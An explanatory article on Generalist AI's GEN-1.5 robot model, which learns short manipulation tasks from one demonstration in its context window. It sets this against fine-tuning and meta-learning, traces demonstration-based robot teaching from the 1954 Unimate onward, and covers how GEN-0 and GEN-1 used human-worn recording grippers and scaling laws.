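# GEN-1.5, the robot model that learns a task from one demonstration

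## What GEN-1.5 is and how a robot model learns a task

GEN-1.5 is a robot foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data that people can direct or adapt to many robot tasks. The American company Generalist AI released it around 19 August 2026. The company's post gives only the month, but Harvey (2026), in *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, reported the release as fresh news on 20 August. To teach the robot a new task, someone places a recording of the task, 3 to 12 seconds long, in the model's short-term input. The robot then attempts the task right away, with no training in between. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks taught this way. A very brief round of training on five minutes of recordings per task raised the average to 83%.

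The robot in these tests had two arms and stood fixed at a table (Фокин, 2026, *Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки*). All ten tasks were short-horizon, meaning each took one or a few movements and lasted seconds. Examples include twisting the lid off a glass jar and unzipping a pencil pouch.

gmagazine described GEN-1.5 as a research release with no public weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained network), no API through which other software could call the model, and no price list. Outsiders who wanted to try it would have had to approach Generalist directly. The company had handled its previous model, GEN-1, similarly in April 2026, when it gave early-access partners the model on the day of the announcement and asked anyone else who was interested to send an email. The GEN-1.5 post, however, does not offer access.

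Three roboticists founded Generalist in 2024, and the company is based in San Mateo, California, according to The Robot Report's *Generalist raises $400M to scale its general-purpose AI models* (2026). Pete Florence, the chief executive, was a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, where he helped create two early robot models, PaLM-E and RT-2. RT-2 was a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot model that usually starts from a pretrained vision-language model and receives its task in words. Andy Zeng, the chief scientist, worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Andrew Barry, the chief technology officer, spent five years at Boston Dynamics on robots that included the humanoid Atlas and the four-legged Spot. Generalist mainly develops the models that control robots, not the machines themselves, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Generalist lève 200 M$ pour accélérer les cerveaux dans la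 robotique*. In June 2026 it raised $400 million at a valuation of $2 billion, in a round led by Radical Ventures, according to Dotson's *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (2026). That brought its total funding to more than half a billion dollars, according to Generalist's *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI*. The investment firm 8VC led a further round in August, days after GEN-1.5 came out. 智东西's *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026) cites a US securities filing in which the company put the amount raised at about $198 million, and reports that the valuation was higher than in June but gives no figure.

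### What a policy does

A model like GEN-1.5 is a policy, a function that turns what a robot senses into its next actions. The policy is π_θ(a | h), the probability that the model assigns to an action a given the recent history h. The subscript θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A teacher can change the robot's behavior by changing either the weights θ or the history h.

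The history h is an alternating record of observations and actions. *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey of the field by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), writes it as h_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), where o_t is what the robot senses at step t and a_t is the command it then carries out. Observations include camera images and proprioception, the robot's readings of its own body, such as its joint angles and how far its grippers are open. Some robots also measure force or touch. GEN-1.5 takes in video, proprioception, other sensor data and language, and outputs 100 actions per second, so a six-second movement consists of 600 commands. When it chooses an action, the model can use the last 30 seconds of input, which is its context window. Older input has no direct effect on what the robot does.

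This kind of control is closed-loop. The policy outputs a short sequence of actions, the robot carries out some of them, and the policy then uses new camera and joint-sensor readings to output the next sequence. Huang and colleagues note that new observations can be used to replace any actions the robot has not yet executed. Suppose a robot is carrying a marker towards a cup and someone bumps the cup a few centimetres to the left. A robot playing back a fixed recording would drop the marker on the table, whereas one under closed-loop control could adjust to the cup's new position, though it might still miss. Roboticists call one attempt by the robot under the model's control a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task.

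Most of the information in the weights comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training on broad data, before anyone teaches the model a particular task. At its release, GEN-1.5 had been pretraining for more than eight months on recordings of people doing physical activities in homes, warehouses, factories and other places. Generalist tracked progress by measuring the model's error in predicting the next action in recordings held back from training.

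Training lowers this kind of error in gradient steps. In each step, the computer draws a batch of moments from the recordings, has the network predict the action at each one, and measures the error L(θ), which is how far the predictions are from what the person did. It then calculates the direction in which a small change to each weight in θ would increase the error, and changes the weight in the opposite direction. In its simplest form, the rule is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) contains the directions for all the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the change. Pretraining repeats this step an enormous number of times.

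The resulting model can already manipulate objects in many ways but still lacks one piece of information. Huang and colleagues give the example of a packing robot that can grasp every part on the table but has not been given the packing order. The scene looks the same whichever order is right, so the robot cannot infer the order from it, and better grasping would not help. Somebody has to supply the missing information, and the methods for doing so differ mainly in where it is stored.

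### One task, three ways to teach it

Generalist illustrates learning from one example with a marker and a cup on a table. This task is not among the ten scored tasks that IoT Tech News (2026) lists, so there is no success rate for it. The model has already been pretrained, and the user wants the marker in the cup.

The established method is fine-tuning, which means training the pretrained model further on data from the one task. A person first records many demonstrations of the task, each with sensor data and usually the actions. People often make these recordings by teleoperation, steering the robot remotely. A computer then runs gradient steps on them, typically tens of thousands for earlier robot models and sometimes far more. GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data per task, which would be about 600 marker demonstrations of six seconds each. Fine-tuning produces new weights, θ_marker,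 and so a new policy, π_θ_marker(a | h). This policy needs no further instruction when the robot has a marker and a cup in front of it, because the weights now encode the task.

Few-step adaptation is the same procedure stopped after one to ten steps. The computer still takes gradient steps on demonstrations of the marker task and produces new weights. For the 83% result, Generalist used ten steps on five minutes of data per task, or roughly 50 demonstrations, which someone still has to record. A fine-tuning run takes tens of thousands of steps, at least a thousand times as many, so few-step adaptation is closer to a short wait than to a job for a training cluster.

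In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user places a single demonstration D in the context window, next to the running history h, and the policy becomes π_θ(a | D, h). Like the history, D is a sequence of observations and actions. Generalist calls a demonstration used this way a physical prompt, by analogy with the text prompts that people give language models. GPT-3 made the text version familiar in 2020 by picking up tasks from an example or two in its prompt. In the marker illustration, the prompt comes from a recording of a human demonstration, and the robot then does the task with its own arms. A 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds of the window for what the robot is currently seeing and doing.

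The network computes each action from D and h together, so a different D can lead to a different action even though the weights stay the same. The weights determine how the model uses an example, and the example determines which of the behaviours within the model's reach the robot attempts. To test whether the demonstration affects what the robot does, Huang and colleagues propose changing the evidence that defines the task, holding the rest of the situation constant, and checking that the behaviour changes to match. For example, with the same marker, cup and weights, a recording of someone tipping the cup over should lead the robot to tip it over. If the robot puts the marker in the cup anyway, it was probably repeating a behaviour learned in pretraining.

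Copying the recorded motion would not be enough, because the robot's cup stands in a different place from the demonstrator's and may have a different height or a wider mouth, and the robot's arms are not human arms. Фокин describes GEN-1.5 as working out the goal of the demonstrated action and then pursuing it with the robot's own body in the current scene. "Goal" is shorthand, since nobody has shown that the network represents one separately. The observable result is that the robot still often completes the task when objects differ in position or size from those in the recording.

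The approaches also differ in what the model retains afterwards. Once D is removed from the window, the policy is π_θ(a | h) again and retains nothing from the marker task. Harvey makes this distinction when he calls GEN-1.5's one-shot ability in-context learning rather than persistent learning. He places the few-step mode closer to the continual learning that the computer scientist Rich Sutton advocates. The distinction is correct for the weights but matters less in practice, because a user can save the recording and load it again tomorrow, and an engineer can discard adapted weights after a single use. Huang and colleagues accordingly treat where a system stores task information separately from how long it keeps it. Reliability is a firmer difference for now, since Generalist says that skills learned in context are more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning.

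A shot is one example of the new task, so a zero-shot attempt has no examples, a one-shot attempt has one, and a few-shot attempt has a few. The terms don't specify how the system uses those examples. Huang and colleagues point to earlier research in which a robot model updated its weights with gradient steps on one demonstration, which is also one-shot learning. In work on language models, "few-shot" usually means several examples in the prompt. Generalist applies the term to its 83% result, where about 50 demonstrations were used to update the weights. The step from 59% to 83% therefore involves both more examples and a different way of learning from them, so it is little evidence of how GEN-1.5 would perform with several demonstrations in its window at once.

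### Why showing can beat telling

A user could also tell the robot what to do instead of demonstrating it. VLAs such as RT-2 work this way, and GEN-1.5 accepts language too. A sentence would probably be enough for the marker task, because "Put the marker in the cup" names both objects and almost any way of getting the marker into the cup counts as success.

Many physical tasks are far easier to show than to put into words. Generalist's example is seating two Lego bricks. "Put the red brick on the blue one" could describe a brick that rests loosely on top, one that sits a row of studs too far over, or one that is pressed fully into place. A fuller instruction would have to cover which studs line up, how to hold the upper brick so that the fingers stay clear of the lower one, at what angle the edges should meet, where to push and when to stop. Most people who can do this have never had to describe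 it. A recording captures the path and timing of the hands as observations and actions, the form that the policy already handles. How a task is done can also matter as much as the result. Huang and colleagues mention a robot that delivers an object to the right place but breaks a requirement to hold it by the handle. A demonstration would show the grip, which a short command could easily leave out.

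A demonstration also leaves gaps, because it shows one way to do a task without showing which features were essential. If the demonstrator used the left hand to put a red marker in a white cup, the recording doesn't show whether the hand or the colours matter. The model has to infer that from what was typical in pretraining, and it can be wrong. A recording of a success also can't show a prohibition, such as never dropping a marker into a cup that has coffee in it. Both kinds of information are easy to state in words. Generalist accepts that language is enough for some tasks, and in Huang and colleagues' scheme, a policy's context can include instructions and corrections alongside demonstrations. A user could then show the robot how to seat the brick and add in a sentence that the colour does not matter.

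## Teaching robots by showing, from 1954 to 2025

### Replaying a motion and copying a structure

The first industrial robot could repeat a job after a worker had led it through the motions once. Its inventor, the American George Devol, applied for a patent in December 1954 under the title *Programmed article transfer*. The application, as quoted in History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*, described "a more or less general purpose machine" for repetitive work. The robot became known as the Unimate. According to The Henry Ford's *Patent, "Programmed Article Transfer," 1961*, General Motors had the first one in a plant in 1961, where it moved die castings.

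The Unimate was a record-playback machine. An operator moved the arm from position to position, and the machine stored the positions and repeated them for every part. *1959*, an account of the rival TransfeRobot, contrasts this with the TransfeRobot's method, in which someone broke the job into separate motions on paper and copied the list onto a cardboard template. Showing was simpler, but the recording contained only positions. The robot's next action depended on how far it had got in the recording, not on where the part was, so every part had to arrive in the same place.

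MIT's Copy Demo of 1970 used a different kind of example, a finished block structure that researchers put in front of a camera. The computer worked out how to build the structure and built an exact copy, as Creative Computing (1977) reported. *What's What* (Winston, 1971) outlined the program modules involved. The example showed the goal but no motion. The robot relied on programs that people had written for blocks to find them in an image, choose an order and grip each one. It could copy a structure that was new to it, but unscrewing a lid would have needed new programs.

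### Training a network to imitate

Later researchers replaced hand-written programs with trained networks, but usually trained a separate policy for each task. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017), Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues instead trained a single policy network, π_θ(a | o, d), which chooses an action a from the current observation o and a full demonstration d. GEN-1.5 uses a physical prompt in essentially the same way.

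They trained the network on pairs of demonstrations of the same task. It received all of one demonstration and a single moment from the other, and had to predict the action at that moment. Because the blocks started in different places in the two recordings, copying the first would give the wrong answer. The network could reduce its error only by extracting the layout from the first demonstration and applying it to the second.

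A simulated arm had to arrange two to ten blocks into a given layout. A hand-written script supplied 1,000 demonstrations for each of 140 training layouts. On 43 layouts not used in training, the network succeeded about 95% of the time when the layout took two stacking moves, about 65% with five moves, and 18% to 24% with eight, depending on the training method.

The network rarely failed because it lost track of longer demonstrations, so that explains little of this drop. The script itself succeeded only 29% of the time on the eight-move layouts. Duan and colleagues found that about 60% of the network's eight-move attempts ended in a handling mistake that the robot could not undo, such as knocking a block off the table, while at most 2.4% ended in the wrong layout. They also trained a version that received only the final layout, which is roughly what the Copy Demo worked from. On new five-move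 layouts it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 64% to 66% for the versions that received the whole demonstration. One explanation they offer is that the final layout doesn't show which block to stack first.

The system had two major limitations. Its input was a list of block coordinates rather than camera images, and every new task was another arrangement of cubes.

In *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017) worked from camera images and used the demonstration to change the model's weights. A single gradient step on one demonstration would normally achieve very little, so they used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights from which one step is enough.

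MAML has two loops. In the inner loop, the computer takes one demonstration of a training task, measures the policy's error on it, L_demo(θ), and takes an ordinary gradient step:

θ' = θ − α∇L_demo(θ)

Here α is the size of the step. In the outer loop, the computer tests the adapted weights θ' on a second demonstration of the same task. It adds up these fresh errors over a batch of tasks i and adjusts the original weights to reduce the total:

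θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σ_i L_fresh,i(θ'_i)

The second gradient is with respect to θ, the weights before the inner step, so it accounts for how the inner step will change them. How well θ performs before that step doesn't matter. After the outer training ends, the user provides one demonstration of a new task, the computer takes the inner step, and the robot acts with θ'.

### A toy example of meta-learning

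A policy with a single weight, θ, is enough to show the effect. Suppose the robot sees a cup at distance o and moves its hand by θ × o. In task A it should touch the cup, so θ should be 1. In task B it should shove the cup away by moving its hand twice the distance to the cup, so θ should be 2. The cup is 1 unit away in demonstrations of A and 2 units away in demonstrations of B. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and demonstrated movements, and α and β are both 0.1.

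Ordinary training on the two tasks together would settle at θ = 1.8, where their summed error is lowest. From there, the inner steps are as follows:

- **Task A:** the policy predicts 1.8 and the demonstration has 1. The gradient is 2 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, so θ' = 1.8 − 0.16 = 1.64.
- **Task B:** the policy predicts 3.6 and the demonstration has 4. The gradient is 2 × (−0.4) × 2 = −1.6, so θ' = 1.8 + 0.16 = 1.96.

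After the step, the error on new demonstrations with the cup at the same distances is about 0.41 for A and 0.006 for B, so B is nearly solved but A is not.

The outer loop corrects for this. With these numbers, the inner step always removes a fifth of the gap to the right weight in A and four fifths in B, so the fresh errors are 0.64(θ − 1)² and 0.16(θ − 2)². At θ = 1.8, their slopes are 1.024 and −0.064, which sum to 0.96. The outer update therefore moves θ to 1.8 − 0.096 = 1.704.

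Repeating the outer update brings θ to 1.2. Before any demonstration, this policy is worse than the one at the ordinary starting point of 1.8, with a total error of 2.6 instead of 0.8. After one step on one demonstration, its total error is about 0.13, compared with 0.42 when starting from 1.8. The best starting weight is close to A because demonstrations of B produce large gradients, which let the policy reach B from further away.

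### What meta-learning achieved on a real robot

Finn and colleagues collected about 1,300 teleoperated demonstrations with a real robot arm and roughly 100 objects. The arm started out holding an item and had to place it in one of three containers, and the demonstration showed which one. With objects absent from the training data, the robot succeeded in 90% of 72 trials. They also trained a network that took the demonstration as an input, as Duan and colleagues had done, but it succeeded only 25% of the time. They attribute this to the small dataset, since earlier work of that kind had used 10,000 demonstrations or more. At this scale, changing the weights used data much more efficiently than conditioning on the demonstration.

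The robot could also learn from a demonstration video without the arm's recorded movements, though success fell to 68%. The inner step then had no demonstrated actions to compare with its predictions, so the outer loop also learned a substitute error function. The videos still showed a robot arm, and Finn and colleagues left learning from videos of people to future work.

The task was in some ways even narrower than block stacking. The researchers programmed the gripper's final opening by hand, so the demonstration only had to determine where the arm should go.

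### Putting demonstrations in context

Policies trained on large robot datasets could later do hundreds of tasks, but they needed many demonstrations for each one. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, put the average at 175 to 250 demonstrations per task in three large projects, and at around 8,000 for complex two-handed work. Several groups tried instead to give robots the in-context learning ability of language models.

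Researchers have used different methods to let robots learn from a demonstration. In *Keypoint Action Tokens Enable In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Di Palo and Johns (2024) relied on a language model's ability to do this. In *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on recordings of real robots. Vosylius and Johns (2024) used mostly simulated recordings in *Instant Policy*. Dreczkowski and colleagues built a system that looks up a demonstration and replays it, without a trained policy.

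| System | Data used to train the policy | Demonstrations per new task | Tasks in the main test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoint Action Tokens (Di Palo and Johns) | No robot data | 10 | 9 everyday tasks | 68% |
| In-Context Robot Transformer (Fu and colleagues) | About 3,100 real recordings | 1 | 12 tasks of placing or poking objects | 79% |
| Instant Policy (Vosylius and Johns) | About 700,000 simulated recordings and a few real ones | 2 | 16 everyday tasks | 89% |
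| Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (Dreczkowski and colleagues) | No trained policy | 1 | 1,000 everyday tasks | 78% |

These rates don't rank the systems, because each group chose its own tasks and its own scoring.

Keypoint Action Tokens treats imitation as text completion. A vision network finds ten points that recur across the demonstrations, such as the handle of a mug. The system writes their 3D coordinates as text, followed by the coordinates that the gripper passed through. GPT-4 Turbo receives ten such examples and a new set of points, with instructions that don't mention robots, and continues the pattern by writing new gripper coordinates.

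The coordinates account for much of this result, though. A diffusion policy, a standard kind of imitation-learning network, reached 59% when Di Palo and Johns trained it on the same ten demonstrations in the same format, but only 10% when they trained it on camera images. The robot also took only one picture, at the start, so it could not correct a movement once it had begun.

Fu and colleagues found that a network may learn to ignore demonstrations. They began with about 2,000 recordings from DROID, a public dataset that many organisations contributed to. In many DROID scenes only one task is possible, for instance because there is only one object on the table, so the network can choose the right action from the scene alone. A model trained only on these recordings scored zero on every test.

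The solution was to record 1,098 demonstrations in scenes that each allowed several tasks, so that the model could tell which one to do only from the prompt. Training on these alone gave 73% success, and adding DROID raised that to 79%. Success fell to 22.5% when the training error also included errors on the actions inside the prompt, possibly because this trained the model to act without using a demonstration.

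The 79% includes half marks for attempts in which the robot picked up the right object but failed to place it. The training data already contained both motions used in the test, so a new task meant familiar motions with a new choice of objects. Fu and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the method to entirely new motions. *ICLR* (2026), a later paper on adding visual reasoning to this kind of imitation, identifies another weakness, which is that the same recorded actions can fit several different aims in a cluttered scene.

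Vosylius and Johns generated recordings to make up for the shortage. Their program placed objects from a library of 3D shapes in a simulated scene, chose random points on or near them, and moved a virtual gripper from point to point, sometimes with an object attached. Each set of recordings showed the same made-up task with the objects in different positions. The movements had to be consistent within a set, but they did not have to be useful or even physically possible. The network received all but one recording from a set and learned to predict the actions in the remaining one. Before the tests on a real robot, it also had some training on real demonstrations of five other tasks.

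Instant Policy's 89% is for the same objects that appeared in the demonstrations. In a separate test on four tasks, Vosylius and Johns used new objects of the same type but with different shapes. Success rose from 40% with one demonstration to 90% with four demonstrations that used different objects, which gives some idea of how much a single example can leave out. The model also worked from 3D shapes without colour, needed other software to pick out the relevant objects, and could handle only fairly short tasks.

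Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3) is the closest of the four to the Unimate. The user describes the task in words, and MT3 finds the stored demonstration of that task whose object is most similar in shape and position. It estimates how the new object is shifted and turned relative to the one in the demonstration, moves the gripper to the matching starting point, and replays the recorded motion from there. The Unimate also replayed recorded motions, but it needed the part to be in the same place as during the recording.

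Recording one demonstration for each of the 1,000 tasks took 17 hours, and the robot also succeeded 68% of the time on 100 further tasks with new objects. In a smaller experiment, Dreczkowski and colleagues found that MT3 with three demonstrations per task beat every alternative they tried, even when the alternatives had 50. But they expect a trained policy to overtake MT3 given enough data, because MT3 can only select one demonstration and can't combine information from several.

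As in 1961, the weakness of replay is that nothing corrects the motion once it begins. MT3 had difficulty putting a plug into a socket, which takes millimetre precision, and folding fabric, which requires adjustments as the material moves. Each task was also a single interaction between one arm, or an object it held, and one target.

### Generalist's Lego robot and the position in late 2025

In 2025, Generalist returned to the idea of the Copy Demo with *The Robots Build Now, Too*, in which a person builds a small Lego structure and the robot copies it. Instead of MIT's hand-written programs, Generalist used a single network that takes in camera images and outputs 100 actions per second. The robot has to select each brick, turn it the right way and press it into place with sub-millimetre precision.

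Generalist tested only structures of three two-by-four bricks in four colours. By its count, three such bricks fit together in 1,560 ways, so with four possible colours for each brick there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 1,560 = 99,840 possible structures. Nobody would record a demonstration of each, so a robot that copies them reliably has to get the design from the example. The example shows only what to build, and the skill of attaching a brick has to be in the weights already. Generalist did not report a success rate or its training data.

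Up to this point, researchers had designed training specifically to make networks learn from demonstrations. Duan and colleagues and Finn and colleagues each needed at least two demonstrations of every training task. Fu and colleagues grouped recordings by the similarity of their written instructions, and Vosylius and Johns generated theirs in matching sets. This kind of training is hard to scale because recordings of ordinary work are rarely sorted into repeated attempts at the same task. GEN-1.5 has no meta-learning loop. Keypoint Action Tokens and MT3 also avoided the special training, but their robots could not adjust a motion after it had started. The range of tasks was also still narrow. MT3 covered by far the most tasks, but each was a single interaction that the robot could complete by replaying a recording almost unchanged.

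## How GEN-0 and GEN-1 cut the data a new task needs

Robot policies had needed many demonstrations of each task partly because robotics had no large store of data comparable to the web, which language models learn from. Physical Intelligence, another company that develops robot foundation models, has explained that developers therefore had to record their own data for each robot and application. Generalist tried to do most of the recording once. It recorded hundreds of thousands of hours of manual work, pretrained a model on them, and tested how little extra data a new task required.

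### Recording people instead of robots

The recordings come from people doing ordinary manual work with a pair of grippers. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes these "data hands" as wearable pincers that capture small movements and visual information. Because the wearer picks things up with mechanical fingers, the recording contains movements that a robot with similar fingers could make. Generalist builds both the recording device and the robot's gripper. Barry, the chief technology officer, said in Automated's podcast interview *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026) that the company does this because it could not find grippers on the market that matched its recordings well enough.

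Generalist spent most of its first year working out how to collect the data. It tried mailing devices to people and asking them to do their laundry, or whatever else they could think of, but many were too confused to take part. It now also works with partner companies that train their own workforces to use the devices. Some people earn extra pay for wearing them during a job they already have, while others are paid just to wear them and choose what to do.

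By November 2025 the dataset had reached 270,000 hours, or about 31 years of continuous recording, according to Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. It was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week, and by April 2026 it had passed half a million hours. By July it covered about 9,000 variations of gripper and tool, according to Generalist's *towards machines with a thousand hands*.

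Teleoperation is more expensive mainly because it needs a robot, which someone has to buy, bring to the site, power and maintain. *YUBI* (2026), a paper on another handheld gripper, adds that the operator needs expertise. A person wearing grippers can walk into a bakery and start collecting data.

Recording is also faster than teleoperation. In *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), which gave this type of device its usual name, UMI, people arranged cups with a handheld gripper more than three times as fast as by teleoperation, and at 48% of the speed of a bare hand. The teleoperators steered the arm by pushing and twisting a small controller called a SpaceMouse. Better controls narrow the gap. With the device in *FOMI* (2026), people recorded an average of 17.8 successful demonstrations in ten minutes without a robot, and 8.4 when they used it to steer one. The number of devices probably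 matters more than the speed of recording, because a factor of two is too small to explain a dataset of half a million hours, and Generalist has made thousands of devices that people can use at the same time.

People also move differently when they teleoperate a robot than when they use the handheld devices. Generalist's *physical commonsense* argues that delays and a weak sense of touch make teleoperators plan each finger placement, which makes their recordings, and the robots trained on them, slow and stiff. Playing the recordings faster doesn't solve this, because objects still fall at their normal speed when the robot moves faster. The handheld devices let people feel the forces on an object, and people have used them to knit, peel potatoes and paint miniatures.

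A person recording without a robot can reach into positions that the robot's arm cannot, and developers then have to find and remove those recordings. *RUMI* (2026) describes a device that shows the wearer an image of the robot in a headset, so that the wearer notices an impossible pose while recording it. The recordings also include human mistakes. Barry said that some of Generalist's robots learned to miss an object before picking it up, because the people in the recordings had often done so and nothing in the training marked the miss as an error.

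According to Generalist's GEN-1 post, the pretraining data for GEN-0 and GEN-1 contained no robot data. The earlier GEN-0 post mentions both robots and recording devices when describing how the company gathers data, so the two descriptions are not fully consistent.

### GEN-0's model size and scaling law

Generalist announced GEN-0 in November 2025, mostly as evidence that more pretraining makes a robot model predictably better. The first experiment tested whether a model of any size could benefit.

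The company trained versions with 1 billion, 6 billion and 7 billion parameters (weights). Throughout pretraining, it measured how well each version predicted the next action in recordings of a long task that it had left out of the training data. The 1-billion-parameter version stopped improving early. The 6-billion version learned more from the data, and the 7-billion version did better still.

Generalist calls the early stop ossification, a term from research on language models, and says that nobody had observed it in robotics before. Researchers had found it in language models with around 10 million parameters, a hundredth of the size of Generalist's 1-billion-parameter model. The company's explanation is that movement and touch take more computation than they appear to. The experiment doesn't locate the threshold precisely, since Generalist tested no version between 1 and 6 billion parameters,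 and the published curves are for a single task. But it suggests that earlier projects could have missed the benefit of more data by using models that were too small, since such a model would have gained little from most of Generalist's recordings.

The second experiment held the model and the task data fixed and changed the amount of pretraining. Generalist pretrained copies of the model on subsets of different sizes, then fine-tuned each copy on the same data for 16 sets of tasks, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. Copies with more pretraining made smaller errors on all 16. The errors followed a power law:

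L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of action trajectories (recorded sequences of movement) in the pretraining dataset. L(D) is the fine-tuned model's error in predicting the next action on the new task, measured on recordings it did not train on. Generalist fits the constants D_c and α to the results for each set of tasks. D_c is the dataset size at which the formula gives an error of 1, and α determines how quickly the error falls as D grows.

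Doubling the dataset changes the error by a factor that depends only on α:

L(2D) / L(D) = (D_c / 2D)^α ÷ (D_c / D)^α = 2^(−α)

If α were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, each doubling of the data would remove about 6.7% of the remaining error, because 2^(−0.1) is about 0.933. Halving the error would take ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much data. If α were 0.3, also an illustrative value, each doubling would remove about 19%, and halving the error would take about ten times as much data.

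Because task data also lowers the error, Generalist can use the formula to estimate how many hours of recordings for one customer's task it could save by pretraining on additional general data. It has also used the formula to predict the error on a clothes-handling task, which involves sorting, buttoning and hanging garments, for a dataset of 1 billion trajectories.

The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that the error approaches zero as the data grows. Two people buttoning the same shirt move differently, and no amount of pretraining would let a model predict which of them it is about to imitate, so some error would always remain.

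### From prediction error to success on a robot

A model with a small prediction error can also still fail at the task. Suppose a robot has to move its hand around a vase, and half of the demonstrators went one unit to the left and half went one unit to the right. A model that predicts the average, straight ahead, has a squared error of 1 every time. A model that always goes left has a squared error of 0 on half of the recordings and 4 on the other half, for an average of 2. The first model has the lower average error, even though it makes the robot knock over the vase.

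*Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field that covers GEN-0's result, concludes that researchers have not yet established a dependable link between this kind of error and success under closed-loop control. One reason is that robot trials are slow, so researchers usually estimate a success rate from tens or hundreds of attempts, which leaves wide uncertainty around any trend.

Generalist tested GEN-0 models on real robots in trials where the evaluators did not know which model was controlling the robot. After fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of task data, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. Different people had recorded the pretraining and task data in different places, so the improvement did not come from overlap between the two. But pretraining did not yet replace a large amount of task data. The best results, which reached 99% in some cases, came from combining the full pretraining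 dataset with all the task data, more than 550 hours of it.

Other groups have since found similar trends with first-person recordings of people, though not always. In *EgoScale* (2026), as the data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, prediction error fell steadily and success on real robots rose. In one *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) experiment, increasing the human data used in pretraining from 100 to 50,000 hours raised success in unfamiliar scenes from 49.1% to 73.2%, while success in clean, familiar scenes stayed between 87% and 89%. A test under familiar conditions could therefore miss most of the benefit.

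*LAPT-Scale* (2026) found a case in which more pretraining data lowered a robot's success rate. The researchers pretrained on videos of people, which lack the robot actions a policy needs, so they had to add action labels. With labels based on estimated hand motion, average success on three real-robot tasks rose from 55% without human video to 75% with 3,000 hours, then fell back to 55% with 5,000. With labels from a network trained to infer actions from the video, success kept rising, to 85%. Each average comes from only 60 trials, but a 20-point drop is larger than chance would usually produce. Generalist partly avoids the labeling problem because its devices record the gripper's movement along with the video.

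Generalist reached a related conclusion about its own data, that quality and diversity matter more than volume. It pretrained models on eight datasets from its partners, which ranged from people doing specific assigned tasks to people doing anything they liked, and then fine-tuned the models on ten sets of long tasks. It measured prediction error and reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the range of actions the model might choose with the action the person took.

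The best dataset depended on the measure. One partner's in-between and do-anything recordings together gave a prediction error about 3% higher than either kind alone, but a divergence 2% to 7% lower. Generalist found that models that are low on both measures tend to do better after ordinary fine-tuning. Models with high prediction error but low divergence tend to keep a wider range of possible actions, which can help if the robot will later learn by trial and error.

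These comparisons are good evidence that the source of the data matters, but weaker evidence that it matters more than the amount. Generalist does not list the sizes of the eight datasets, and the prediction errors within each group of tasks differed by less than 5%.

### GEN-1 and its hour of robot data

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with more data, more computing power and several new methods. Generalist tested it on three tasks against the November version of GEN-0 and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

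| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns best isolate the effect of pretraining, since they compare the same kind of model with and without it. Pretraining more than tripled the average success rate. It helped most with the vacuums, where a model without pretraining almost never succeeded.

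GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data for each of these results. Its pretraining data came from people, so it had to learn both the task and how to control that robot from that hour. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps. This is a better measure of progress than comparing GEN-1's one hour with GEN-0's 5.6 or 550 hours, because those GEN-0 figures come from a different set of tests.

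Generalist had already shown in March that adapting to a new robot could be quick. It had agreed to run GEN-0 at a trade show on a robot that did not yet exist, with two Universal Robots arms on a mobile base. According to Generalist's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo*, two days after the robot arrived at the office, it was packing a box with delicate paper and cardboard parts, the task for the show. The company recorded no data in the exhibition hall and reports that the robot performed there as it had in the office.

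How much a model has to change depends on which tool serves as the robot's hand. In July 2026 Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1 for various tools. The size of the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights was between 2.5% and 11.4% of the size of the original weights. A power screwdriver required a larger change than a pair of tongs. Fine-tuning for a whisk changed the part of the network that processes sensor data far more than fine-tuning for a vegetable peeler did, probably because the whisk's thin wires are hard to see.

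The rise from 64% to 99% has several causes, and Generalist has not separated their effects. It extended and improved the pretraining, and it also used reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts a task and training makes the actions that led to good results more likely. This is how the robot could become faster than the people who demonstrated the task. GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's model π0 with identical boxes. Generalist doesn't explain in the post whether the hour of robot data includes the robot's own practice.

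People also guided the training, although the post gives few details. Barry described a similar correction. A robot kept failing to push a hose into a foam pad because the original demonstrations lacked a small extra movement. He spent about two hours recording just that movement and retrained the model overnight. The next day, the robot pushed the hose in correctly.

Other changes affected how the trained model runs. A robot can't stop mid-movement to wait for a large network to finish computing. Generalist therefore trains the model to process sensor data and produce actions at the same time, an approach it calls Harmonic Reasoning, and GEN-1 used a new version of it. For these reasons the company describes GEN-1 as a system, not just a set of weights. One hour of data was enough for the whole system, but a developer with only the pretrained weights might need more.

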